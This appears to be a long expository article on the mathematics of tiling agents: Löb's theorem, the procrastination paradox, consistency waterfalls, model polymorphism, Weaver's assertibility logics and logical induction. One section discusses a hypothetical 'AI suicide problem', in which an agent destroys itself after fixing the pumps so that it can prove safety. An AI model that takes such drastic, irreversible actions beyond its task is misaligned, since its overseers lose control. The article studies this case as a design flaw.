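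The button gives a proof that the theories are unsound. Let *L*ₙ be the sentence "somebody presses the button after step *n*". Agent *n* follows the rule of pressing the button at step *n* unless Tₙ proves *L*ₙ. Each theory Tₙ can then prove the following:

1. If agent *n* + 1 presses the button, *L*ₙ is true.
2. If agent *n* + 1 doesn't press it, Tₙ₊₁ proves *L*ₙ₊₁.
3. Whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, so in that case somebody presses the button after step *n* + 1, which is also after step *n*. *L*ₙ is true again.
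4. Therefore *L*ₙ.

For every *n*, Tₙ proves *L*ₙ, so agent *n* doesn't press the button. No agent ever presses it, then, and every theory in the sequence has proved a false sentence. The argument applies only to sequences that arithmetic can describe, as a reader of *Results from MIRI's December workshop* pointed out, but an agent could hardly use any other kind.

A model of a theory is a collection of objects in which all the theory's axioms, and therefore all its theorems, are true. The standard model of arithmetic contains just the ordinary whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A nonstandard model also contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. A theory that has only nonstandard models is consistent, but some of its theorems are false of the ordinary numbers.

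This matters because the agent counts time in whole numbers. In a nonstandard model, "somebody presses the button at some step" can be true because the press happens at one of the extra numbers, which comes after every step the machine could ever reach. The agent's belief is therefore consistent, but it doesn't ensure that the button ever gets pressed.

So a sound agent can't completely trust its successor's theory at every step of an endless sequence. The falling sequence keeps complete trust but has to end. The alternative is to trust the successor's proofs only for some kinds of sentences.

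### The consistency waterfall

In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein (2013), working with Paul Christiano, makes a small change to Marcello's waterfall. The extra axiom of Tₙ is now that Tₙ₊₁ is *consistent* unless *n* codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Each theory therefore proves that the next never contradicts itself, but not that everything the next one proves is true.

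Consistency still lets the predecessor trust some of what its successor proves. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves "the pumping station never floods", and a program can check whether the station floods at any given step. If the station did flood, it would flood at some step, say step 412. Tₙ₊₁ could then prove that the station floods by working through the check for that step. That would make Tₙ₊₁ inconsistent, but Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. So Tₙ can conclude that the station never floods.

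The same reasoning works for every Π₁ sentence, meaning a sentence of the form "for every *x*, such-and-such holds" where a program can check each case. If such a sentence is false, a finite computation will show it. To approve its successor, an agent that uses Tₙ has to show that the successor takes only actions it has proved in Tₙ₊₁ to meet a goal of this form. "The world is not destroyed by time *t*, for any *t*" has the right form if a program could in principle simulate the world.

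"Somebody presses the button at some step" doesn't have this form. If nobody has pressed the button after a million steps, somebody still might, so no finite check can refute the sentence. Tₙ therefore can't conclude that the sentence is true because Tₙ₊₁ proves it, and the agent presses the button itself. The consistency waterfall avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox.

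Its theories are also sound if they are consistent, because the only axiom that Tₙ adds to Peano arithmetic is true whenever Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. To show that T₀ is consistent, Fallenstein first supposes that ZFC is inconsistent. Some smallest number *n* then codes a contradiction in ZFC. For this *n*, the extra axiom of Tₙ has no effect, so Tₙ proves the same things as Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ is then Peano arithmetic plus the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, Tₙ₋₂ adds a claim about that theory, and so on down to T₀. ZFC can prove that every theory in this finite stack is consistent. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".

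If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that it is, and from that prove its own consistency, which ZFC can do only if it is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are then also consistent, because an inconsistency in any of them would make the one before it inconsistent.

These definitions, read as a set of equations, have exactly one solution, up to logical equivalence, even though each theory refers to the next and there is no last one to start from. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* reports that Will Sawin suspected this and was right. The result is another way of stating Löb's theorem.

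### Making ordinary goals fit

Few goals take the form "nothing bad ever happens", and comparing the expected utility of two actions doesn't obviously fit that form either. Fallenstein and Soares make the comparison fit by discounting. The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, multiplies it by that step's weight, and adds up the results. The weights must have a finite total.

If an agent gives successive steps the weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and gets utility 1 at every step from the moment it presses the button, two steps are enough to refute the claim that waiting at the first step is at least as good as pressing. An agent that waits gets nothing from the first step, and the remaining weights add up to ½, so its total can never exceed ½. An agent that presses at once already has ½ + ¼ = ¾ by the second step.

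In general, the agent adds all the remaining weight to the utility an action has accumulated so far, then compares the sum with the utility the default has accumulated so far. If the action is worse, this comparison will show it after finitely many steps. "This action is at least as good as the default" is therefore a Π₁ sentence, as long as a program can compute the utilities, the weights and their total as exact fractions. The predecessor can then trust a successor that proves this sentence.

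But discounting changes the goal, because the agent now wants to press the button early and the original agent didn't care when it did. How much of a loss this is depends on how many worthwhile goals really can be achieved late just as well as early. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* suggests that trust in Π₁ sentences may be exactly right for tiling agents, because it seems to be the most trust they can have without procrastinating.

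Successors in the consistency waterfall can also prove slightly less than their predecessors. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, and Tₙ₊₁ can't prove its own consistency. But the loss is much milder than in the falling sequence. Logicians measure the strength of a theory by its proof-theoretic ordinal. Fallenstein shows that from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal, because ordinals can't keep decreasing forever.

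A commenter on the workshop post objected that sequences like these are pointless, because T₀ already proves everything the later theories prove, so an agent could just use T₀ throughout. Fallenstein replied that adding "T₀ is consistent" to T₀ gives a stronger theory, so the same objection would rule out every sound theory. And an agent that uses T₀ can approve a successor that uses T₁, but not one that uses T₀. This reply is convincing, but it also shows that the design is awkward, since the agent has to change its theory every time it wants to go on existing.

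### Model polymorphism

Parametric polymorphism, which researchers later renamed model polymorphism, lets the agent keep the same theory. It adds a symbol, κ (kappa), to the language of arithmetic to stand for an unspecified whole number. Under the new axioms, if κ is greater than 0 and this same theory proves a sentence about κ, then the sentence is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

The theory can almost prove that whatever it proves is true, but each use of this principle lowers κ by 1, and the theory can't prove that κ is large enough, or even that κ is greater than 0. If it could prove κ > 0, it could also prove that any sentence that doesn't mention κ, such as 0 = 1, is true if the theory proves it. By Löb's theorem, the theory would then be inconsistent.

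From outside the theory, we can see that it is true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect. If every theorem is true when κ is 5, then the new axioms are true when κ is 6, because they mean only that every theorem is true when κ is 5. We can repeat this step to reach any number.

Suppose that an agent at step 10 will act only if it can prove that the station won't flood from step 10 through step 10 + κ. Its successor at step 11 uses the same theory and rule, so it will act only if it can prove that there will be no flood from step 11 through step 11 + κ. When κ is greater than 0, the predecessor can trust whatever the successor proves, with κ replaced by κ − 1. It can therefore conclude that there will be no flood from step 11 through step 10 + κ. The successor's range ends one step later than the predecessor's, which makes up for the 1 subtracted from κ, so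 the predecessor only has to prove that its own action causes no flood at step 10. When κ is 0, step 10 is the only step its proof has to cover.

The agent can therefore approve an exact copy of itself, and we can conclude from outside that the station is safe for as many steps as we like. The agent itself knows only that the station is safe for κ steps.

The agent doesn't procrastinate either. If its goal is for somebody to press the button by step 10 + κ, it can show by the reasoning above that waiting is fine when κ is greater than 0. But when κ is 0, the deadline is now. The agent can't prove that κ is greater than 0, so it can't prove that waiting will achieve the goal, and it presses the button.

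The main drawback is that nobody has a good account of what κ is supposed to mean to the agent. A person who wants to prevent floods, for example, doesn't want to prevent them for some unspecified number of steps. According to the write-up of MIRI's summer workshop, such an agent also trusts itself about only a subset of its goals. Participants in the December workshop found that under one version of the design, an agent would lose mathematical strength when it rewrote itself.

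Model polymorphism is closer to working software than the waterfalls are. HOL4 is a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, and it uses higher-order logic (HOL). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that Ramana Kumar and collaborators had already defined inside HOL4 what it means for HOL to prove something and what counts as a model of HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, used these definitions to implement the principle "if φ is provable, then φ". They avoid Löb's theorem by assuming that a large cardinal exists, which HOL doesn't prove. To extend the principle to model polymorphism, they need an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

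"Fallenstein's monster", which Soares wrote up, combines ideas from two of the repairs, the consistency waterfall and model polymorphism, to handle goals that don't obviously fit the Π₁ form. Fallenstein said it looked "rather grafted together" and hoped to replace it with something prettier.

### Changing what the agent has to believe

Weaver (2013), an outside mathematician, discusses Marcello's waterfall and parametric polymorphism in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. He calls both constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable unless the problem changes. He suggests, for example, letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. This makes the problem much easier but removes most of the reason for building a successor.

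Weaver's own construction replaces truth with *assertibility*. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. His theories prove that all their own theorems are assertible, and they avoid Löb's theorem because they have no general rule that whatever is assertible is true. The first agent may act if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible, or makes it assertible that the goal is assertible, and so on up to κ₁ layers. Its successor may use only κ₂ = κ₁ − 1 layers, and the next agent one fewer again.

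All these agents use the same theory, and each can approve the next. But a sequence of ordinary whole numbers can't fall by 1 forever, so some of the κs must be nonstandard, as in the models above. Weaver's rule requires only that the successor take *some* permitted action, and activating the next agent counts as one. It seems every agent could use its turn to do that, so his design probably allows procrastination too.

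*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines the standard logics of knowledge and belief, on which most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely. It shows that several of these logics become inconsistent once they include sentences that refer to themselves, and it proposes two replacements that do not. For an agent that builds successors, that would remove the danger of inconsistency. But consistency alone does not stop an agent from putting the task off forever, since the agents in Marcello's waterfall never press the button even though that system is consistent.

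## What would count as a real solution?

By the summer of 2015, two designs, the consistency waterfall and model polymorphism, could overcome both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. But researchers at MIRI's workshop that summer regarded neither as the final answer. In a report on the workshop, Demski admits that nobody had explained this dissatisfaction well enough, and that having answers to both test problems made it harder to see what was wrong with them. A prize for passing those two tests would have rewarded designs that the researchers themselves found unsatisfactory.

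The participants therefore looked for harder tests, and Demski describes three. In each, an agent has excellent evidence about a reasoner just like itself, but Löb's theorem keeps it from using that evidence.

### A lemma on another machine's screen

The new tests grew out of an older difficulty, which Fallenstein describes in *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a post from the first day of MIRI's December 2013 workshop. An AI that reasons in Peano arithmetic comes across an automated theorem prover and verifies that it uses Peano arithmetic too. The prover's screen then displays a lemma that the prover has just proved and that the AI could use. The AI can show that the lemma has a proof, but it can't infer the lemma itself, because that step needs the soundness assumption. Naturalistic trust is the ability to take that step, and so to rely on reasoning that happens out in the world.

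Weaver gives a version in which the agent builds the prover as an assistant. When the assistant reports a theorem, the agent can fetch the proof and check every line, but it already knows how the check will turn out. Sometimes the proof is astronomically long, so the agent can't check it. The agent may still have a short proof that the long one exists, and even a program that would write it out. It then knows that it could prove the claim given enough time, but it still can't act on the claim.

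### Imitating a copy

Imagine that two copies of the same agent run identical pumping stations with the same water level. Choosing a setting takes a day of computation. The first agent started a day early and has just switched to the fast setting. The second can prove that the first takes only actions it has proved safe, so it could save a day of computation by switching too. None of the designs from the previous years allows this. The second agent can prove only that a proof of "the fast setting is safe" exists, so it repeats the computation.

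An agent in one of the waterfalls trusts its successor's theory, so it could imitate the successor if both were running at the same time. But a copy of the agent would use the agent's own theory, which the agent can't trust.

Model polymorphism comes closer, though as Demski puts it, such an agent trusts its copies on future decisions but not on the current one. Suppose the copy has proved, at step 10, that the fast setting causes no flood from step 10 through step 10 + κ. The agent can use this result only if κ is greater than 0, and only with κ − 1 in place of κ, so it learns that there will be no flood through step 9 + κ. It still needs to rule out a flood at step 10 + κ. A successor's range starts later and would cover that step, but a copy deciding about the same step has the same range as the agent. When κ is 0, the agent learns nothing from the copy, even though it only needs to know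 about the present step.

### Reading one's own notebook

In the notebook test, the agent has to trust its own past self. Its memory is nearly full, so it starts writing results in a notebook. It proves an important and difficult theorem and writes it down. A week later the question comes up again, and the agent finds the entry. It knows that it writes down only what it has proved, so it concludes that the theorem has a proof, but once again it can't conclude that the theorem is true.

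Results in the agent's own memory needn't cause this trouble, because its designers can program it to trust its memory. If the agent later considers changing that program, that is a decision about its future self, and the earlier designs may help. The notebook is different because it belongs to the outside world. But the boundary is hard to draw. A commenter on Fallenstein's post imagined a program that finds a proof, records on the hard drive that a proof exists, and then restarts. The record could be seen as part of the program's own reasoning or as a message from another program.

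Another commenter pointed out that anyone could build an AI with the same code and put "2 + 2 = 5" in its memory. A real agent would have to worry about forged entries, but the test covers only what the agent can infer when it is sure who wrote the entry and how.

Demski says that most of the designs would fail the notebook test but doesn't go through them one by one. In a waterfall, each theory supports trust in the next, but the notebook entry comes from an earlier version of the agent. With model polymorphism, the agent can't prove that κ is greater than 0, which it would need to do to get from "this theorem has a proof" to the theorem itself.

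### Wanting to be rid of oneself

Suppose the agent at the pumping station must prove, before taking any action, that the action will never lead to a flood. If the agent keeps running, the outcome depends on its own later decisions, which it can't prove safe because of the Löbian obstacle. If it instead fixes the pumps at a setting it can analyse directly and then destroys itself, there may be a short proof that no flood will follow. Demski calls this the AI suicide problem and writes that most logical agents with a strong safety requirement have it.

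A waterfall agent avoids the problem by moving to the next theory, which may take only a small edit to its software. But it wants to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code, whereas Fallenstein and Soares expected a self-improving AI to leave most of its architecture intact most of the time.

The test is therefore whether an agent can trust an exact copy of itself. Model polymorphism passes, since an agent that uses it can approve an unchanged copy at the next step. Yudkowsky argued that it fails in spirit, because the agent trusts the later version only because it is later. In his view, the agent still wants its successor to be different, and the passage of time happens to provide that difference. Demski wasn't sure how to write a stricter test that would capture this complaint.

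### Treating "provably provable" as good enough

At the December 2013 workshop, Weaver suggested changing what the agent may act on without changing its theory. Ordinarily, the agent acts when it has proved that an action is safe. Under Weaver's simple rule, it may also act when it has proved that the action's safety is provable, or provably provable, and so on. In symbols, a proof of □safe or □□safe permits the action just as a proof of safe does. Demski calls this the box-ignoring system.

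For example, suppose the lemma on the prover's screen, *A*, would show that opening a certain valve is safe.

1. The agent proves *A* → safe.
2. It can therefore prove □(*A* → safe), because its theory can reproduce the check of that proof.
3. It has established how the prover works, so when *A* appears on the screen, it proves □*A*.
4. It combines lines 2 and 3 to get □safe.
5. The rule lets it act on □safe, so it opens the valve.

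The notebook test has the same result, since reading an entry adds a box to it and the box doesn't change what the agent does. Following the rule isn't reckless either. If Peano arithmetic is sound and proves that *A* is provable, then *A* is provable, so the agent could have found a plain proof with enough time.

But the permission has to stay outside the theory. Suppose the designers instead added a rule of inference that let the agent deduce *A* from "*A* is provable", where "provable" includes proofs that use the new rule. Let *P* be the sentence "the enlarged theory proves *A*". If the old theory proves *P*, then the enlarged theory also proves *P* and can use the new rule to deduce *A*, so *P* is true. The old theory can formalize this argument, so it proves □*P* → *P*, and by Löb's theorem it proves *P*. The enlarged theory can then deduce *A*, whatever *A* is.

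Weaver did not think the simple rule was enough. In one of his examples, an agent has proved "either this action is safe, or its safety is provable" but has proved neither half. The action is safe in either case, but the rule doesn't allow the agent to act on this sentence. In another, the agent has proved that for every step *n*, "there is no flood at step *n*" is provable, but it can't conclude that there will never be a flood. No consistent theory of this kind can make that inference in general. Such a theory can prove that, for every number *n*, "*n* does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable. Either *n* doesn't code one, and a computation confirms this, or it does, and then the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. If the theory could then conclude that *no* number codes such a proof, it would prove its own consistency.

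An agent that ignores mentions of provability wherever they occur in a sentence can turn a theorem into a false statement. For example, Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1". Removing the mentions of provability gives "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver's fuller proposal uses assertibility, his substitute for truth, together with a "box rule" that if the agent may take an action given *A*, it may also take that action given "*A* is assertible". His theories prove that everything they prove is assertible. They also allow some inferences about assertibility that fail for provability. For example, if every instance of a claim is assertible, so is the general claim, which deals with the floods. In the either-or case, both *A* and the provability of *A* imply that *A* is assertible, so the agent can conclude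 this without knowing which half is true. Weaver shows that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, these theories never prove that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, or that it is assertible that it is assertible, for any number of layers. However, the agent has to give up the law of excluded middle, the rule that every sentence is either true or false, for sentences about assertibility.

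None of this lets an agent approve a successor, because permission to act on provable sentences one at a time doesn't justify trusting proofs that nobody has found yet. Weaver agrees that delegation is the harder problem.

The simple rule also fails the imitation test, because the agent can't tell from watching its copy how many boxes the copy's proof had. The table gives the verdicts in Demski's report, with a dash where the report gives none.

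| Design | Löbian obstacle | Procrastination paradox | Imitation | Notebook | Self-destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcello's waterfall | Passes | Fails | Fails | – | Fails |
| Consistency waterfall | Passes | Passes | Fails | – | Fails |
| Model polymorphism | Passes | Passes | Fails | – | Passes, though Yudkowsky disagreed |
| Weaver's simple rule | Fails | – | Fails | Passes, in a sense | – |

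### Somebody has to do the checking

The unknown number of boxes, which Fallenstein and Yudkowsky both raised as soon as they heard Weaver's idea, looks like a technicality. If the theorem prover displays anything that the simple rule would allow it to act on, then when *A* appears, the agent can prove that *A* is true with *some* number of boxes in front of it. The agent may act on a statement with one box, or with 1,584, but not with an unknown number. Showing the number beside the lemma on the screen would remove the difficulty.

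Fallenstein defends the agent's refusal with a parable. A young mathematician tells you a surprising theorem. She hasn't proved it, but she heard it from her thesis advisor, who uses the same standards of proof as she does. The advisor heard it from *her* advisor, and so on, back through an infinite past. Each has carefully checked that the previous one reasons correctly. Although nobody has ever proved the theorem, the student is satisfied, and even says that infinitely many people have proved it, each in a slightly different way.

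This is the procrastination paradox in reverse, since each mathematician leaves the proof to the one before. Fallenstein concludes that in any satisfactory solution, something must decrease as we trace the chain back, so that after finitely many links we reach someone who did the work. Here the number of boxes decreases, because a prover that takes *A* from a screen showing 1,584 can display it only with 1,585 or more. An agent that insists on seeing the number therefore insists on a guarantee that the chain ends. Unlike the falling sequence of theories, this guarantee involves no loss of mathematical strength, because every agent in the chain uses Peano arithmetic.

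A commenter on Demski's report made a similar objection to the imitation test itself. Suppose Omega, a perfectly reliable predictor, tells the agent it is about to open the valve. The agent knows that it takes only safe actions, so it concludes that opening the valve is safe, and opens it. The same reasoning would lead it to take any action Omega named. The commenter thought that an agent therefore *shouldn't* be able to imitate its copy in the original test, and that for every decision, some version of the agent must actually have done the checking. On this view, model polymorphism's caution is an advantage.

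Demski accepted the point and amended the test. The agent must now know that its copy made the decision without imitating another copy, or at least that the chain of imitation ends somewhere. This rules out Omega's trick, but it doesn't fix the waterfalls or model polymorphism, which still don't let the agent infer "this is safe" from "my copy proved this safe". It helps Weaver's rule a little. If the agent knows that its copy found a plain proof, it has only one box to deal with. But a copy that imitated nobody might still have acted on a proof that a proof exists, so the agent would need to know more than the amended test requires.

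Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to reply that infinite chains of advisors occur only in infinitely large worlds, which cause many other problems. But ordinary mathematics can describe such worlds, so an agent's theory can describe them too, and a bad argument about them can become a real contradiction. If the mathematicians in the parable used a theory that assumed its own soundness, one could turn their story into a formal proof that the theory is inconsistent. In any case, Omega's trick needs no infinite past, because the agent's reasoning is already circular when it uses its own decision as evidence for that same decision.

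### Agents that don't always know what they know

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach instead tries changing the standard rules of knowledge and belief so that Löb's theorem no longer follows from them. The three facts about provability used in Löb's proof become rules about belief. One rule is that an agent believes every theorem of the logic. Another, which philosophers call positive introspection, is that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it.

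The most common logic of belief has all three rules and also requires that agents never believe a contradiction. It becomes inconsistent if the agent can form self-referring sentences. The requirement makes "if I believe a contradiction, it is true" a theorem, because the condition never holds. The agent therefore believes this sentence, and by Löb's theorem it also believes the contradiction. The usual logic of knowledge, S5, fails as well. It includes negative introspection, the rule that an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't. Together with the rule that whatever is known is true, this implies positive introspection. Jaakko Hintikka's weaker logic of knowledge drops negative introspection but keeps positive introspection, so it has the same problem.

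Both of Ahrenbach's logics drop positive and negative introspection, for knowledge and for belief. In the "reasonable" logic, an agent can't believe a claim, such as that it will rain, while also believing that it doesn't know the claim is true. The "supported" logic allows this, and forbids only believing a claim while *knowing* that one doesn't know it's true.

The agent loses some access to its own mind, so it can know a theorem without knowing that it knows it, or believe something without believing that it does. Ahrenbach offers a weak replacement, that if the agent knows something, it doesn't know that it doesn't know it. But he notes that this already followed from the rule that whatever is known is true, so the agent gains nothing. Losing this access would be awkward for an agent that keeps its conclusions in a notebook. It could infer that an entry was true if it knew that the entry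 recorded knowledge, but it often can't tell which of its conclusions are knowledge.

A more serious problem is that both logics block Löb's theorem but keep two rules that are enough for a simpler contradiction, the knower paradox. The rules are that whatever is known is true and that every theorem is known. Let *N* be the sentence "the agent does not know *N*". If the agent knew *N*, then *N* would be true, so the agent would not know it. So the agent doesn't know *N*. But that is what *N* states, so we have proved *N*. Since the agent knows every theorem, it knows *N* after all. Because this argument needs only those two rules, and not introspection, the logics are not safe for an agent that can form sentences like *N* about its own knowledge. A logic of belief alone would avoid this argument, because beliefs can be false.

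A proof-based agent, whose beliefs are theorems, couldn't use Ahrenbach's approach because the agent's designers can't drop positive introspection. For provability, positive introspection is the principle □*A* → □□*A*, and a theory without it is too weak to reason about checking proofs.

One possibility is that the agent's beliefs are estimates. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses heuristic estimators, which revise a best guess about a mathematical claim as they receive new arguments. If such an estimator trusted itself, an argument that a further argument exists would be enough to change its estimate, before anyone had found the further argument. The notebook test requires this kind of trust. The paper suggests that Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule it out, though later arguments could still change any estimate the agent reached this way.

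## Does reasoning with probabilities remove the obstacle?

Löb's theorem is about proof, and an agent doesn't need proof to act sensibly. A predecessor at the pumping station might settle for being 99% confident that its successor will choose a safe setting. If Löb's theorem has no counterpart for high probability, the theorem doesn't rule out that confidence.

Stuart Armstrong showed in 2013 that the obvious probabilistic counterpart of Löb's theorem is false. The counterpart replaces "provable" with "has probability at least *t*", where *t* is any fixed number above 0 and the theory itself assigns the probability. Under it, a theory that can prove "if *Q* has probability at least *t*, then *Q*" can also prove *Q*.

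For a counterexample, let *Q* be "0 = 1" and let *t* be 90%. The theory can prove that 0 is not equal to 1, so it can also prove that it gives "0 is not equal to 1" a probability of at least 99%. If it can prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that "0 = 1" has a probability of at most 1%. It can therefore prove "if 0 = 1 has probability at least 90%, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false. The supposed theorem would then imply that the theory proves 0 = 1, which a consistent theory can't do. The same argument works for any *t* above 0.

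A proof-based theory can't avoid the obstacle this way, because it can't prove that "0 = 1" has no proof. The usual proof of Löb's theorem also fails with probabilities. It requires that if *A* is provable, then it is provable that *A* is provable, and the probabilistic version of this holds only approximately. If *A* has a probability of at least 90%, the theory may be almost certain only that *A* has a probability of at least 89.9%. This gap can be as small as we like but never zero, and Löb's argument requires it to be zero.

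This removes an objection to trusting a successor but gives no reason to trust one. The sentence in the counterexample is trivially true and doesn't bear on pump settings whose safety is still an open question. Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong didn't show that any probabilistic agent tiles. Losing Löb's theorem also has a drawback, which *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* points out. If two programs each cooperate if they can prove that the other will, Löb's theorem implies that they do cooperate, but this argument doesn't carry over directly to programs that rely on probabilities.

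### Probabilities about probabilities

Armstrong's argument requires a theory that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and it isn't obvious that such a theory can exist. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then form the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true."

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced that Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz had found what it called a loophole in Tarski's theorem. They replaced truth with a probability function, Pr. This function must be coherent, meaning that its values could come from spreading a total weight of 1 over the possible models of the language. So every contradiction gets probability 0, and every tautology gets 1.

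Pr should also assign the right probabilities to statements about its own values. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* begins with a strict version of this requirement. Whenever Pr(*A*) lies strictly between two fractions, Pr must assign probability 1 to the statement that it does, and whenever Pr assigns probability 1 to such a statement, the statement must be true. No function can satisfy this. Let *G* be the sentence "Pr(*G*) is less than 1". If Pr(*G*) is less than 1, Pr must assign probability 1 to the statement that it is. That statement is *G*, so Pr(*G*) is 1, which is a contradiction. If Pr(*G*) is 1, then *G* must be true, so Pr(*G*) is less than 1, which is also a contradiction.

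Christiano and his co-authors still require the theory to be certain of every true claim of this kind, but they no longer require every such claim it is certain of to be true. For example, let *G* now be "Pr(*G*) is less than 0.3". If Pr(*G*) were 0.2, the theory would be certain that Pr(*G*) was below 0.3, so it would give *G* probability 1, not 0.2. If Pr(*G*) were 0.4, the theory would be certain that it was above 0.3, so it would give *G* probability 0, not 0.4. Similar contradictions rule out every other value except 0.3. The theory is then certain that Pr(*G*) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but not that it is exactly 0.3. It assigns probability 0.3 to Pr(*G*) being very slightly below 0.3, because *G* states that Pr(*G*) is below 0.3.

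The paper uses a fixed-point theorem from topology to show that such a function exists. The proof assigns each candidate function the set of all coherent functions that describe the candidate correctly. The theorem guarantees that some function belongs to its own set, which means that it describes itself correctly. The proof doesn't give a way to compute this function, and Demski and colleagues regard the scheme as computationally infeasible.

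The theory also can't be certain of the general principle that Pr describes itself correctly, even though the principle is true. Suppose it were certain of the principle and of Pr's coherence, and let *G* again be "Pr(*G*) is less than 1".

1. The theory can reason that if Pr(*G*) were less than 1, Pr would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is *G* itself. So Pr(*G*) would be 1, a contradiction.
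2. The theory is therefore certain that Pr(*G*) is 1, which means that *G* is false. It gives *G* probability 0.
3. But if Pr(*G*) is 0, the theory must be certain that Pr(*G*) is less than ½. It is then certain of *G*, so Pr(*G*) is 1, another contradiction.

*reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the theory can't assign a probability above 0 to the principle and its own coherence together. The theory therefore can't start by giving the principle a small probability and raise it as evidence comes in. An agent that used this scheme would be in much the same position as the proof-based predecessor. The agent's designers could justify a general belief about its reasoning that the agent itself could not hold.

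### Nobody presses the button, with probability 1

Demski notes in a workshop report that Christiano's scheme fails on a probabilistic version of the procrastination paradox. At the time, Demski didn't know whether the scheme overcame the Löbian obstacle.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* works through a simpler case. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers whether a program's probability of producing a particular output is above or below a given value, even if the program consults the oracle. It avoids liar-type contradictions because it may answer either way when the probability exactly equals that value.

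Imagine an endless row of agents. Each agent asks the oracle whether the probability that a later agent presses the button is less than 1. If it is, the agent presses. If it is exactly 1, the agent may press or not. We can now show that the probability of somebody pressing is 1 from any point on:

1. Suppose the probability that agent 5 or a later agent presses is below 1.
2. The probability that agent 6 or a later agent presses can't be any higher, so it is below 1 too.
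3. Agent 5 therefore presses.
4. So the probability that agent 5 or a later agent presses is 1, which contradicts line 1.

Nothing in this argument makes any particular agent press the button. The oracle can consistently report that somebody will certainly press it even though no agent does. The proof for Christiano's scheme is similar. In both cases the agents' confidence is circular, even when it is expressed as a probability.

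Fallenstein suggested restricting the agents to goals for which sufficiently late actions make very little difference. Discounting has this effect, so the button would get pressed. But a participant in the discussion asked whether we want such goals. They imply that a flourishing civilisation that lasted long enough and then died out would be almost as good as one that lasted forever.

### Prices for unproved sentences

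*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that, unlike the 2013 scheme, a computer could in principle run. The algorithm assigns probabilities to logical sentences and revises them every day. The paper treats these probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 60 cents represents a probability of 60%.

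Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems, much as mathematicians might add checked proofs to a public database. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell based on the prices. Their running time may increase each day, but no faster than some polynomial in the number of days, such as its square or cube.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. We calculate both by valuing its shares in every way that the theorems published so far allow. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that none of these traders can exploit.

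For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears in the database on day 20, the most the trader could lose before then is $9.50, on 19 shares that might be worthless. After that, every share is certainly worth $1. The trader is $500 ahead by day 1,000, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day. This market isn't a logical inductor, because a logical inductor's price would have to rise.

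More generally, an inductor can't keep making a mistake that some fast program could profit from forever. It often learns a pattern long before it has the proofs. For example, if there is no efficient way to predict very distant digits of π, it learns to give each one about a 10% chance of being a 7 until that digit is computed.

Liar-type sentences would still cause trouble if traders could switch abruptly between buying and selling. One such sentence is "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader that bought whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold otherwise would profit at every price. The framework therefore requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle at that price.

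The algorithm combines more and more traders, each with a limited budget, into one large trader. Each day it finds prices that limit how much the large trader can gain, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The limit is half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, and so on, so the large trader never gains more than $1 in total.

An inductor for Peano arithmetic also learns to trust Peano arithmetic, within limits. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day *n* to "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as *n* increases. It learns to trust stronger theories in the same way, as long as they are consistent. But the probability it assigns to "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which sets no limit on the length of proofs, approaches neither 1 nor 0. An agent with beliefs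 like these could be very confident that its successor would never come across a contradiction in practice, without claiming the general knowledge that Gödel's theorem forbids.

### Trusting tomorrow's price

The self-trust theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues concerns what an inductor believes today about a price it will set later. Let *A* be a sentence, let *p* be a threshold, and let *I* be a number that measures whether the later price is above *p*. If the later price is *p* or less, *I* is 0. If it is more than a small margin above *p*, *I* is 1. Within the margin, *I* rises steadily from 0 to 1. The theorem states that, for a suitable sequence of sentences, one for each day,

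today's expectation of (*I* if *A* is true, otherwise 0) ≥ *p* × today's expectation of *I*,

apart from an error that shrinks to zero as the days go by. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later price *A* above *p*, it already gives *A* a probability of at least *p*.

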